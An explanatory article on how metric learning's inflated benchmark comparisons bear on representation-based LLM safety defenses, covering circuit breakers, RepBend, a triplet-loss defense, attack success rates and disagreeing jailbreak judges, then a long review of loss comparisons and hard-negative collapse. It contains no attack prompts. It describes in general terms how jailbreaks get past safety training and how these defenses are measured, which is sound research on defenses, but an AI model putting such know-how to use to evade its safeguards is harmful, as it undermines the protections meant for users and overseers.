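# What metric learning's replication crisis implies for representation-based LLM safety defenses

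## Contrastive training and defenses that change a model's hidden states

Metric learning trains a neural network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar inputs far apart, and is best known for its use in image search and face verification. Since 2024, several research groups have used closely related training methods to build representation-based defenses for large language models. These defenses fine-tune a model to change the vectors it computes internally when it handles harmful content, with the aim of preventing a useful answer even when a user has got past the model's ordinary safety training.

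Metric learning is a much older field than research on these defenses. Around 2020, researchers compared its published methods again under equal conditions and found that much of the reported progress disappeared. Researchers have done very little work on whether the defenses' reported gains would survive a similar comparison.

### Embeddings, anchors and margins

A network converts each bird photograph in a collection into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers are coordinates, so each photograph is a point in a space, and any two photographs have a distance between them. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) used 128 numbers per image in its experiments, but two are enough for an illustration.

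A well-trained network places two photographs of robins near each other and a photograph of a sparrow farther away, regardless of light or pose. Users can then search with a picture, because the network can embed it and return the nearest stored images. The method also works for classes that were absent from the training data, so it suits face verification, where a system compares the distance between the embeddings of two faces, often of people not in the training data, with a threshold.

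Training such a network requires examples of which photographs should be near each other. One photograph serves as the reference, or anchor. A positive is an example that should lie near the anchor (another robin), and a negative is one that should lie far from it (the sparrow). Suppose the network currently puts the anchor at (0, 0), the second robin at (0.3, 0.4) and the sparrow at (0.6, 0). The positive is then 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is 0.6 from it, so the positive is closer, as it should be, but by only 0.1.

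A loss turns this situation into a single number that training tries to lower. The classic contrastive loss works on pairs:

L = [d_p − m_pos]+ + [m_neg − d_n]+

Here d_p is the distance within a positive pair, d_n is the distance within a negative pair, and m_pos and m_neg are fixed thresholds. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Many implementations set m_pos to 0. With m_pos at 0 and m_neg at 1, the two robins contribute max(0, 0.5 − 0) = 0.5 and the sparrow contributes max(0, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4, for a loss of 0.9. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which pulls the robins together and pushes the sparrow away. Once the sparrow is a full unit away, it adds nothing to the loss.

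In theory this has a weakness, which Musgrave and colleagues point out: the same thresholds apply to every pair. Two species of gull may differ in little more than the colour of their legs, while a gull and a hummingbird differ in almost everything, yet the loss demands the same separation for both. The triplet loss asks only for a relative ordering:

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]+

Here d_ap is the distance from anchor to positive, d_an is the distance from anchor to negative, and the margin m is how much larger d_an must be than d_ap for the loss to reach zero. With a margin of 0.2, the loss for the three birds is max(0, 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.1. If training moves the sparrow out to 0.7, the loss falls to zero and this triplet no longer affects the network, even though the two robins are still 0.5 apart. The contrastive loss for the same arrangement would be 0.8, and it would keep pulling the robins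 together.

A triplet that already satisfies the margin has zero loss, so the network learns nothing from it. This limits training because networks learn from small batches of images. In the experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, a batch held four images from each of eight classes, which gives 2,688 possible triplets (32 anchors, 3 positives for each, 28 negatives for each). As training goes on, more of these triplets satisfy the margin, and performance levels off. Practitioners address this with mining, which means choosing or generating the examples on which to compute the loss. The obvious choice is a hard negative, one that the model currently places close to the anchor. However, using only the hardest examples can make training unstable or even end in collapse, where many different inputs receive nearly the same embedding. Practitioners therefore often prefer negatives that are close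 to the anchor but still farther away than the positive. Others have trained a second network to generate difficult negatives that the batch lacks.

### Hidden states, jailbreaks and attack success rate

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, by adding an update to the vector from the previous layer. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vectors.

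Hidden states and embeddings are both vectors with measurable distances and angles between them, and training with a loss can move either. An embedding is a final output to be compared with other embeddings, whereas a hidden state is an intermediate result that every later layer computes on, so moving it changes what the model writes. The defenses rely on this effect, which can also cause damage.

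A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training and obtain a harmful answer. To test a defense, researchers run an attack on each request in a list of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack obtains an answer scored as harmful. A second model, called a judge, usually does the scoring.

Judges of attack success can disagree widely. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked a model protected by circuit breakers with 41 harmful requests and scored the answers with two widely used judges. The attack success rate was 90% (37 requests) with the judge from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, but 29% (12 requests) with the StrongREJECT judge. Simko and colleagues suspect that the HarmBench judge tends to decide based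 on an answer's opening tokens, even when the rest is nonsense. This is a particular problem when evaluating these defenses, because nonsense is one of their intended outputs.

A low attack success rate is also not enough by itself, since a model that answered every prompt with noise would have a rate of zero. Papers on these defenses therefore report general capability and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. These results depend heavily on the prompts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that its defense barely lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 8.05 to 8.00. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) gave a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 harmless requests that sound like harmful ones, and found that 77% of the replies were incoherent. The two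 results are compatible because the prompts differ, but the second would have been hard to predict from the first. Wertheizer and colleagues measured incoherence separately because a garbled answer is not a refusal, so counting refusals would have missed the problem.

### Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defense

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in June 2024. They argued that refusal training teaches a model to decline but leaves the harmful capability intact, so an attacker who gets past the first few words meets no further obstacle. Circuit breakers act on the hidden states that arise while the model is producing harmful text. Fine-tuning pushes these states away from their original directions and holds the hidden states on ordinary conversation in place. A model that begins a harmful answer should then break off into a refusal or gibberish. Because the defense targets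 harmful output rather than a particular attack method, Zou and colleagues argued that it should also work against unfamiliar attacks. Across ten test conditions, including one with no attack, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B.

RepBend, introduced in April 2025 in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two training terms used in circuit breakers, one that pushes harmful hidden states away from their original positions and one that holds harmless states in place. It adds a third term that draws the hidden states on harmful requests together, towards something like a common direction of refusal. This was meant to make the model refuse consistently, since a model whose harmful states are merely scattered may ramble. A fourth term keeps the model's next-token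 probabilities on safe text close to those of the original model. Yousefpour and colleagues reported that RepBend reduced attack success rates by up to 95% and outperformed circuit breakers.

The triplet defense, from Simko and colleagues later in 2025, uses the triplet loss from metric learning. For harmful content, the loss pushes the new hidden state to be closer, by a set margin, to the average of the other harmful hidden states in the batch than to its own old position. For harmless content, it keeps the new hidden state closer to its old position than to that harmful average. The method explicitly separates harmful from harmless content, which neither predecessor does, and both parts of its loss use relative distances. Simko and colleagues present it as a generalization of both predecessors.

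A model that already has safety training refuses most plain harmful requests, so those requests rarely bring out the hidden states that matter. Simko and colleagues therefore added an optional step, also taken from metric learning, in which a small network generates hard negatives during training. These are harmful hidden states that resemble harmless ones.

AnchorRep, from September 2026, pushes a model's hidden states on harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model, so that an attack developed on one model should fail on another. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines contrastive training with reinforcement learning to separate safe from unsafe trains of thought in models that reason before they answer. Its March 2026 abstract reports average safety improvements of 82.1% for the reasoning and 89.6% for the final answer, while the abstract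 on the ICML website reports 79.0% and 87.7%. The gap is small, but papers in both fields sometimes rank one method above another on smaller differences.

### Use in released models

Little public information exists on whether anyone relies on these methods outside research. The clearest case is Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states. Gray Swan (2024), the company of several circuit-breaker authors, released it in July 2024 with a free web demo and a paid API. In November 2026, Gray Swan's home page promoted two other products, a tool for testing AI agents and a classifier that runs outside the model and blocks dangerous inputs and outputs, but did not mention Cygnet.

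Among the large developers, xAI came closest to committing to circuit breakers. In a draft risk policy of February 2025, xAI (2025) named them among the safeguards it "may potentially utilize". By August, they were no longer on the list in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which included safety training, system prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, 2026, lists the same three kinds of safeguard. xAI may still have used circuit breakers, since both documents describe their lists as open to change.

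Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice at the forum's member companies, lists fine-tuning on examples of refusal and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as the common ways to shape a model's behaviour. According to the survey, attempts to remove dangerous knowledge by changing how a model structures information internally are exploratory, and their effectiveness is uncertain.

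At least one large deployed system uses hidden states for safety, but its developer only reads them and does not change them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes, small classifiers that take the model's hidden states as input and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. They appeal largely because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the hidden states. Even reading hidden states this way is not yet routine. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) lists problems that keep probes from wide adoption, including the blurred line between defensive and offensive security work and the overhead of scoring every token.

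No major developer appears to have announced a flagship model that uses circuit breakers, RepBend or the triplet defense. The evidence for these methods therefore comes from research papers, mostly from experiments on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and above all from the papers' tables comparing defenses.

In these tables, each new defense beats the earlier ones. RepBend beat circuit breakers in the paper that introduced RepBend, and the triplet defense beat both in the paper that introduced the triplet defense. Wertheizer and colleagues then ranked AnchorRep above all three, partly by defining a target zone that only AnchorRep reached consistently. One requirement of the zone is that over-refusal rise by at most 8 points, and AnchorRep's worst rise was 7.7. None of this is improper, and each new method may well be better than the last. But metric learning papers reported similar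 results for years, until Musgrave and colleagues tuned old and new losses with equal care and found that most of them performed about the same.

Metric learning and representation-based defenses use related losses, and both fields tend to rank methods by benchmark tables, so some of metric learning's errors may also appear in research on defenses. But similar losses don't prove that the failures will match, because a defense, unlike a bird classifier, faces an adversary who searches for its weak points.

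## Metric learning losses compared under equal tuning

Between 2016 and 2019, many papers proposed new metric learning losses and reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Reported improvements over the triplet loss approached 50%. Musgrave and colleagues examined these papers and some of their code, found that many of the comparisons were unfair, and retrained 13 losses under equal conditions. The best loss was then no better than the contrastive loss on one of three datasets and about three points better on the other two.

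The three datasets were the standard ones in the field. CUB200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Cars196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car. Stanford Online Products (SOP) has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products, or about five per product. By convention, researchers train on half of the classes and test on the other half, so the network has to embed kinds of object it has never seen.

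### Flaws in the published comparisons

Researchers in this field rarely train a network from scratch. They usually start with one trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tune it with a metric learning loss. The choice of network therefore affects accuracy even before fine-tuning. Musgrave and colleagues measured how often three popular networks, with no fine-tuning, placed an image of the right class nearest to a test image. On Cars196, the rate was 33.9% for GoogleNet and 46.9% for BN-Inception. A new loss tested on BN-Inception and compared with older results from GoogleNet would start with a 13-point lead.

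One widely cited paper from 2017 used a third network, ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues do not name the paper, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that fits, *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*. That paper's results table lists the new method at 72.7% on SOP and the best earlier method at 69.5%, without showing that they used different networks. Before any fine-tuning, ResNet50 scores 7.7 points higher than GoogleNet on SOP, more than twice the 3.2-point lead in the table. Fine-tuning may shrink that advantage, but readers could not tell from the table how much of the lead came from the new method.

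Embedding size also varied, and longer embeddings usually give higher accuracy. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, listed the settings of 12 published methods and found that 64-dimensional embeddings had been compared with embeddings of 512 or more dimensions.

Other differences were harder to see because authors left them out of their papers. Most reported resizing the training images, cropping them at random, and flipping half of them. The released code for some papers also varied the size and shape of each crop, which helps prevent overfitting. Musgrave and colleagues found that the code for one 2019 paper froze some of the network's internal scaling parameters during training. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on CUB200, but the authors had not mentioned the freezing in the paper. Fehérvári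 and colleagues also found unreported tricks, and could not reach the best published results without them.

Most authors also had no validation set, a separate group of images for choosing settings. They measured accuracy on the test images at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. Accuracy fluctuates during training, so the highest value is partly luck. Settings chosen this way also suit those particular test images and may work less well on others.

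Few papers gave confidence intervals, although many of the improvements were only a few points. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) trained each loss five times and found standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 points on CUB200. With that much variation, a one-point difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

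The gains of more than 100% had another cause. Authors rarely ran the contrastive and triplet losses themselves and instead copied very low scores from earlier papers. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of these scores to a 2016 paper that had introduced a competing loss. Its implementation used only one pair for every two images in the batch, and one triplet for every three. In the 32-image batches described earlier, that would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs, or about 10 of the 2,688 possible triplets. The implementation also set the triplet margin to 1, whereas the best value tends to be around 0.1. When all embeddings have length 1, as they did in the experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, the largest possible distance between two embeddings is 2, so a margin of 1 requires a gap of half that distance.

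Researchers thus compared a new method they had tuned using the test set with an old method that someone else had implemented badly. This can happen without dishonesty, because copying a published number is quicker than running an experiment and can look more neutral.

### Recall@1, NMI and MAP@R

Metric learning papers mostly reported two accuracy measures, and both missed important differences. Recall@1, also called Precision@1, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, so it ignores everything beyond that neighbour. Musgrave and colleagues drew three artificial embedding spaces with clearly different separation between the classes, and all three scored nearly 100% on Recall@1.

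To compute normalized mutual information (NMI), researchers sort the test embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, then measure how closely the clusters match the classes on a scale from 0 to 100. With thousands of small classes, even meaningless clusters match fairly well. Musgrave and colleagues computed NMI for untrained networks with random weights, which scored 14 to 24 on CUB200 and Cars196 but 73 to 81 on SOP. The fully trained networks of Roth and colleagues scored between 88 and 91 on SOP, so their results were closer to those of untrained networks than they appeared.

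Musgrave and colleagues preferred a stricter measure, mean average precision at R, or MAP@R. Let R be the number of other images that share the test image's class. The researcher retrieves the R nearest images and computes

MAP@R = (1/R) × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(R)]

where P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i if the i-th image is correct, and zero if it is not. The final score is the average over all test images.

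Suppose R is 10. If only the nearest image is correct, P(1) is 1, all other terms are zero, and the score is 10%. If the nearest and the tenth are correct, P(10) adds 2/10 and the score is 12%. If the two nearest are correct, P(2) adds 1 and the score is 20%. The score is 100% only if all ten are correct. Recall@1 would be 100% in all four cases. MAP@R also fluctuated less between checks during training, which makes it easier to decide which version of a network to keep.

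### The 2020 experiment and its results

Musgrave and colleagues used BN-Inception for every loss, with the same embedding size, image preparation, batch size and optimizer. They varied only each loss's own settings, such as the margin.

To choose these settings, they divided the training classes into four parts. They trained on three parts, measured accuracy on the fourth, and rotated until each part had served once for validation. They scored each combination of settings by its average accuracy over the four rounds. For each loss on each dataset, a Bayesian search tried 50 combinations, using the scores so far to choose the next one. The search did not use the test classes. For 14 methods and three datasets, it required 8,400 training runs.

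The researchers then made ten final runs for each loss with the best settings and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. Each run produced four networks, one for each rotation. The results in this table are for the 512-number embedding made by joining the four networks' 128-number embeddings.

| Method and year | Type | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 14.21 | 5.91 | 23.44 |
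| Contrastive, 2006 | Embedding | 26.53 | 24.89 | 44.39 |
| Triplet, 2006 | Embedding | 23.69 | 23.02 | 43.37 |
| NT-Xent, 2016 | Embedding | 25.09 | 24.40 | 45.31 |
| ProxyNCA, 2017 | Classification | 24.21 | 25.38 | 47.22 |
| Margin, 2017 | Embedding | 23.09 | 24.21 | 41.82 |
| Margin per class, 2017 | Embedding | 23.71 | 23.11 | 43.32 |
| Normalized softmax, 2017 | Classification | 25.25 | 26.00 | 47.13 |
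| CosFace, 2018 | Classification | **26.70** | 27.57 | 46.92 |
| ArcFace, 2019 | Classification | 26.45 | 27.22 | **47.41** |
| FastAP, 2019 | Embedding | 23.53 | 23.14 | 43.57 |
| SNR, 2019 | Embedding | 25.75 | 25.03 | 44.54 |
| Multi-Similarity, 2019 | Embedding | 24.70 | **28.07** | 45.79 |
| Multi-Similarity with miner, 2019 | Embedding | 26.52 | 27.01 | 46.55 |
| SoftTriple, 2019 | Classification | 26.51 | 27.08 | 47.35 |

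*MAP@R in percent, from Musgrave and colleagues. Bold marks the best result on each dataset. Embedding losses compare the images in a batch with one another. Classification losses compare each image with learned reference vectors for the training classes.*

Thirteen years of new losses had brought no measurable improvement on CUB200. The contrastive loss is 0.17 points behind the best method, well within the confidence intervals, and it ranks first by Precision@1, with 68.13%.

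Results on the other two datasets are better. The best method beats the contrastive loss by 3.18 points on Cars196 and 3.02 points on SOP, and the confidence intervals don't overlap on either dataset. Picking the best method after seeing the results slightly overstates its advantage, but choosing CosFace in advance for all three datasets would still have gained 2.7 points on Cars196 and 2.5 on SOP. Musgrave and colleagues call the improvements over time "marginal at best", which is fair for CUB200 but a little harsh for the other two. The relative gain on Cars196 is 13%, which is real but far below 100%.

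Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, whichever loss was used. On Cars196, the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, raised the score from 5.91 to 24.89, and the best loss scored three points higher. The contrastive loss therefore achieved about 86% of the total improvement, and its share on SOP is about the same. The differences between losses are also smaller with a single network instead of four joined ones. The best method then leads the contrastive loss by 0.3 points on CUB200, 2.1 on Cars196 and 2.0 on SOP.

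No loss performed best on more than one dataset. Two of the three best performers, CosFace and ArcFace, came from research on face verification. Metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, though they are not specific to faces.

The triplet loss did worse than the contrastive loss on all three datasets, despite its theoretical advantage. Musgrave and colleagues took results like this as a warning about theoretical explanations in general, because if a method's gain does not exist, the explanation for it must be wrong. A sensible rationale for a loss is weak evidence that it will do better in practice.

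The experiment also included one direct test of mining. Multi-Similarity comes with a miner that keeps a negative only if it is closer to the anchor than the farthest positive, and keeps a positive only if it is farther away than the closest negative. With the loss and network unchanged, adding the miner raised MAP@R by 1.8 points on CUB200 and 0.8 points on SOP, but lowered it by 1.1 points on Cars196. The confidence intervals do not overlap on any of the three datasets, so these differences are unlikely to be noise. Testing only on CUB200 would have made the miner look like a clear success. This inconsistency across datasets is a much milder problem than the collapse that can follow from training on only the hardest negatives, and it would be easier to miss.

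### Agreement and disagreement with two other comparisons

Fehérvári and colleagues, at Amazon, had compared 12 methods the year before. They used embeddings of 64 numbers for most methods and batches of 120 images, and chose settings with a grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list. Several older methods scored much higher than their published results. On Cars196, Recall@1 rose from 51.5% to 60.9% for the triplet loss and from 58.1% to 73.3% for a 2017 clustering loss. Several of the strongest published results fell, one from 84.2% to 75.9% and another from 79.6% to 70.4%. Some of these changes came from the network and the embedding size, which such a comparison is meant to control for.

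However, Fehérvári and colleagues did not find a flat trend. Their results on Cars196 ranged over 17 points, from 59.5% to 77.0%, compared with 35 points in previously published results. One likely reason is that their tuning was less thorough. Musgrave and colleagues also object that the study covered mainly methods from 2017 or earlier and did not address tuning on the test set.

At about the same time as Musgrave and colleagues, Roth and colleagues compared 14 losses on ResNet50, using small grid searches around the values that each loss's inventors proposed. This search was narrower than 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization and could disadvantage a loss whose original settings suit a different network. They still reached a similar conclusion, that the losses perform much more alike than the literature suggests. On CUB200, Recall@1 ranged from 59.6% to 63.1% across all the losses, excluding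 deliberately weaker ways of choosing triplets.

Their most useful result on the triplet loss is that its performance depends on how the triplets are chosen. On Cars196, it reached 70.6% with random triplets and 72.5% with semihard negatives, meaning those that are farther from the anchor than the positive is. With negatives from the whole range of distances, it reached 79.1%, only 2.6 points below the best loss in the study. Changing how the triplets were chosen moved the result by 8.5 points, about as much as replacing the loss. These results show that Fehérvári and colleagues were premature in calling further comparisons against the triplet loss "obsolete and unnecessary" after they tested it with semihard negatives and found it to be among the worst methods.

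The losses performed similarly in both 2020 studies, but their order differed. Musgrave and colleagues found that the margin loss ranked last on CUB200 and SOP, while Roth and colleagues found that it ranked first on both. SoftTriple was near the top in one study and near the bottom in the other. The studies used different networks, ways of choosing training examples and measures of accuracy, so neither result has to be wrong. But a practitioner can learn very little about which loss to use from a ranking that changes when two careful groups make different reasonable choices.

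### Batch size and learning rate

The main objection to Musgrave and colleagues' experiment is that they held some important settings fixed. For every loss, they used batches of 32 images and a network learning rate of 0.000001, where the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Using the same settings for every loss can be unfair, since some losses may need large batches to perform well.

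Batch size most clearly affected FastAP, which was among the weakest methods with batches of 32 images. When Musgrave and colleagues repeated the CUB200 experiment with batches of 256, FastAP caught up with the other methods, whose results stayed roughly the same. This supports the conclusion that the losses perform alike, but it also means that FastAP's low scores in the main tables reflect the batch size at least as much as the method.

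Musgrave returned to the question five years later in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025), which reports tens of thousands of training runs with DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained network. In these runs, classification losses worked well even in small batches, while embedding losses improved as batches grew and overtook classification losses at around 256 to 512 images per batch.

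Small batches may explain part of the three-point deficit that remained for the contrastive loss on SOP. In the 2020 experiment, which used batches of 32, all five classification losses beat every embedding loss on that dataset. Musgrave and colleagues did not report a large-batch experiment for SOP, but Berton and colleagues found that embedding losses did better on it with batches of 256. The two results come from different networks, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

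The learning rate could matter even more, since Berton and colleagues describe the effect of a poor choice as catastrophic. They found that 0.000001 was a good value on average, which Musgrave and colleagues had also used as their fixed rate in 2020, though with a different network and optimizer. Classification losses need a second learning rate for their reference vectors, and its best value was about a million times higher. The 2020 experiment correctly included this second rate in its search, but it did not test whether each loss would have performed better with its own learning rate for the network.

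A smaller concern is that every loss received 50 rounds of search, regardless of how many settings it had. Fifty rounds cover four settings much less thoroughly than one, which may have held back the more complicated losses. None of the researchers whose methods Musgrave and colleagues criticized appears to have published a reply, so these objections come mostly from the original paper's supplementary results and from later experiments.

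### Comparisons since 2020

DeMoor and Prevost (2024), in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, came closest to repeating the experiment with newer methods. They introduced a loss and tested it with the same kind of procedure: 50 rounds of Bayesian search, four-fold cross-validation and ten final runs. They switched to ResNet50 for CUB200 and Cars196 and covered only six or seven losses for each dataset.

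On CUB200, the researchers' own loss scored 28.47 by MAP@R with four joined networks. The contrastive loss scored 25.90, and HIST, a loss from 2022, scored 26.42. On Cars196, Multi-Similarity from 2019 scored highest at 35.25, ahead of the researchers' loss at 32.38 and HIST at 31.17. On SOP, ProxyNCA from 2017 scored highest at 48.90, just ahead of the researchers' loss at 48.45. So newer losses did not generally beat those of 2017 to 2019, and the one clear exception was the researchers' own. Their stake in the method doesn't make the result wrong, and they reported the datasets where their loss was beaten, but a test by people with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

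DeMoor and Prevost also trained single networks with 512-dimensional embeddings on all the training classes, using the settings that the search had found for the smaller networks. Multi-Similarity, the winner on Cars196, fell from 35.25 to 15.01. Most other losses fell by only a few points, and their own loss now came first. The settings for Multi-Similarity probably did not suit the new setup. Even after a careful search, researchers can't assume that settings tuned for one experiment will work in another.

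Berton and colleagues began with all 34 losses in a widely used software library, searched over learning rates for each, and kept the best 12, which included the contrastive and triplet losses. The choice among these 12 made little difference on CUB200 and Cars196, where the results were noisy, but it still mattered on the two larger datasets. On CUB200, DINOv2 with no fine-tuning did about as well as the fine-tuned versions, which suggests that the dataset is no longer useful for telling good losses from bad ones. The comparison has two weaknesses. Keeping only the top 12 makes those losses look more alike. The researchers also left each loss's own settings at the library's defaults, after finding them nearly optimal in almost all cases.

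Better pretrained networks have since raised accuracy. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (Patel, Tolias and Matas, 2024) reported a Recall@1 of 97.2% on Cars196 and 90.8% on SOP, compared with 85.5% and 76.2% for the best results of Musgrave and colleagues. Patel and colleagues combined large pretrained networks with a new loss and very large batches, so the loss cannot account for the whole difference. They also noted that tuning on a proper validation set was still not standard practice, four years after Musgrave and colleagues had criticized its absence.

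The most recent comparison is less careful about tuning. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance & Greediness*, tested seven losses on five datasets, training only a small set of layers on top of a frozen pretrained network. Four different losses had the highest Recall@1 on at least one dataset. On CIFAR-10, a simple set of small images in ten classes, five of the seven losses scored between 91% and 93%. On Cars196, scores ranged from 10.9% to 42.9%. Zeng and colleagues used mostly fixed settings and did not run an equal search for each loss, so the wide range on Cars196 may reflect unsuitable settings as much as the losses themselves.

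The flat trend has therefore held up reasonably well, except that losses do differ on larger datasets and their ranking depends on the batch size. No later study with equal tuning has reproduced the steep year-by-year improvement reported in the original papers. But nobody seems to have repeated the full 2020 experiment with a broad set of losses from the 2020s, so the evidence on the newest methods is thin.

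### Whether "replication crisis" is the right name

In psychology's replication crisis, researchers repeated published experiments and often failed to find the reported effects. Much of what happened in metric learning was different. For example, the inventors of the margin loss reported a Recall@1 of 63.6% on CUB200 with ResNet50. Roth and colleagues nearly reproduced this result, obtaining 63.1% with the same loss and type of network.

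The comparison with the triplet loss did not hold up. That 63.6% was 21 points above the triplet loss's published 42.6%, but the triplet result came from GoogleNet, with an embedding half as long. When Roth and colleagues gave the triplet loss the same network, embedding size and way of choosing negatives, it scored 62.9%. Almost the entire lead had come from differences other than the loss. A paper on a language-model defense could likewise report an accurate attack success rate for the new method and still make a misleading claim that it beats the old one.

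Fehérvári and colleagues had a similar experience with ranked list loss, a 2019 method. They reproduced the published results, but performance fell sharply once they reduced the embedding from 512 numbers to 64 and removed some extra features of the network. They suspected that those extras, not the loss, had produced the high scores. On SOP they never got the method to train successfully, which is closer to an ordinary failed replication.

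Mucsányi and colleagues use the term "evaluation scandals" and list eight similar cases in other areas of machine learning, from face detection to question answering. They estimate that metric learning lost more than four years of research effort, plus the time practitioners spent on complicated methods when a simple one would have worked. "Scandal" implies more blame than the evidence supports, since most of the flaws were common practice and easy to overlook. "Replication crisis" is acceptable shorthand if it refers to the claims of superiority, because those are the claims that failed when other researchers tested them.

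Some of the individual scores may also have been unreliable. Choosing settings on the test images tends to produce scores that are too high for new images, and leaving out a trick that adds two points makes results hard to reproduce from the paper alone. Musgrave and colleagues showed that both practices existed but did not measure how much each had inflated the published scores.

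## Why training on the hardest negatives can collapse an embedding

All the losses in the equal-tuning comparison trained successfully and differed only in performance. But training on only the hardest negatives can make the embedding collapse, meaning that the network gives every image nearly the same embedding. This can happen even though those negatives are the network's worst mistakes and should be the most useful training examples. Researchers have offered several explanations, and some have trained on hard negatives without trouble.

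### FaceNet and semi-hard negatives

The best-known report of this problem is in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), the paper on Google's face recognition system of the same name. Schroff and colleagues used the triplet loss on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people. Each embedding had 128 numbers and a length of 1, and the margin was 0.2, measured on squared distances. Searching the whole collection for the closest face of another person would have taken too long, so they searched within each batch, usually of about 1,800 faces. Even then, the hardest negatives could lead to a collapsed model early in training. They mention this in one sentence and don't report how often it happened or with which settings.

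Their solution was to choose semi-hard negatives, which lie beyond the positive but still within the margin:

d_ap < d_an < d_ap + m

In the earlier bird example, the second robin was 0.5 from the anchor and the margin was 0.2, so semi-hard negatives are between 0.5 and 0.7 away. The sparrow at 0.6 is therefore semi-hard. Another sparrow at 0.3 would be excluded, even though the network has wrongly placed it closer to the anchor than the second robin.

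Semi-hard mining thus ignores the mistakes that would do most harm in a search. It can also run short of examples, because fewer negatives fall inside the narrow band as training goes on. FaceNet's progress slowed drastically after 500 hours of training, and full runs took 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

### Noisy directions and weak pushes

*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for the collapse. The first is noise. A training step pushes the negative directly away from the anchor, but both positions contain random error. A sideways error of 0.1 turns the direction of the push by about 6 degrees when the two points are 1 apart, but by 45 degrees when they are 0.1 apart. Successive steps therefore push a very hard negative in almost random directions, and the pushes largely cancel out.

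The other reason applies to losses that use squared distances, as FaceNet's did. The gradient, which determines how far a step moves each point, is proportional to the distance. Suppose the positive is 1 from the anchor and the negative is 0.32 from it. The pull on the positive is about three times as strong as the push on the negative, and the push shrinks to zero as the negative approaches the anchor. This imbalance eventually gathers all the points in one place. Wu and colleagues recommended plain distances instead, because they make the pull and the push equally strong.

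Random negatives have the opposite problem. Points spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions are almost all about 1.41 apart (the square root of 2), with a standard deviation of only 0.06. Most random negatives are therefore too far away to produce any loss. To get a wider range, Wu and colleagues introduced distance-weighted sampling, which picks a negative at distance d with a probability proportional to

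min(λ, 1/q(d))

where q(d) describes how common that distance is among random pairs. Dividing by q(d) makes rare distances come up about as often as common ones, and the cap λ limits how often the method picks the very closest, noisiest negatives.

On SOP, with networks trained from scratch, switching from semi-hard to distance-weighted sampling raised Recall@1 from 47.4% to 54.5% for the triplet loss with plain distances. The switch added only 0.7 points for the margin loss, which the same paper introduced, and lowered Recall@1 from 49.4% to 39.2% for the contrastive loss. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor settings caused the drop. They reported no run that used only the hardest negatives, so their explanations of collapse are based on mathematics and a simulation.

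### Why renormalizing cancels most of the push

Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, gave a more detailed account. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Let S_ap, S_an and S_pn be the similarities of anchor and positive, anchor and negative, and positive and negative. The loss is a smooth relative of the triplet loss with no margin:

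L = −log [ exp(S_ap) / (exp(S_ap) + exp(S_an)) ]

It falls as S_ap rises and S_an drops. Suppose for now that training could move the three embeddings f_a, f_p and f_n directly. One step would change them as follows:

f_p becomes f_p + β f_a

f_n becomes f_n − β f_a

f_a becomes f_a + β f_p − β f_n

The positive moves in the direction of the anchor's vector, the negative moves in the opposite direction, and the anchor moves towards the positive and away from the negative. The size of all these moves is β = α exp(S_an) / (exp(S_ap) + exp(S_an)), where α is the learning rate. Multiplying out the new vectors gives the new similarities, before any correction for length:

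S_ap' = (1 + β²) S_ap + 2β − β S_pn − β² S_an

S_an' = (1 + β²) S_an − 2β + β S_pn − β² S_ap

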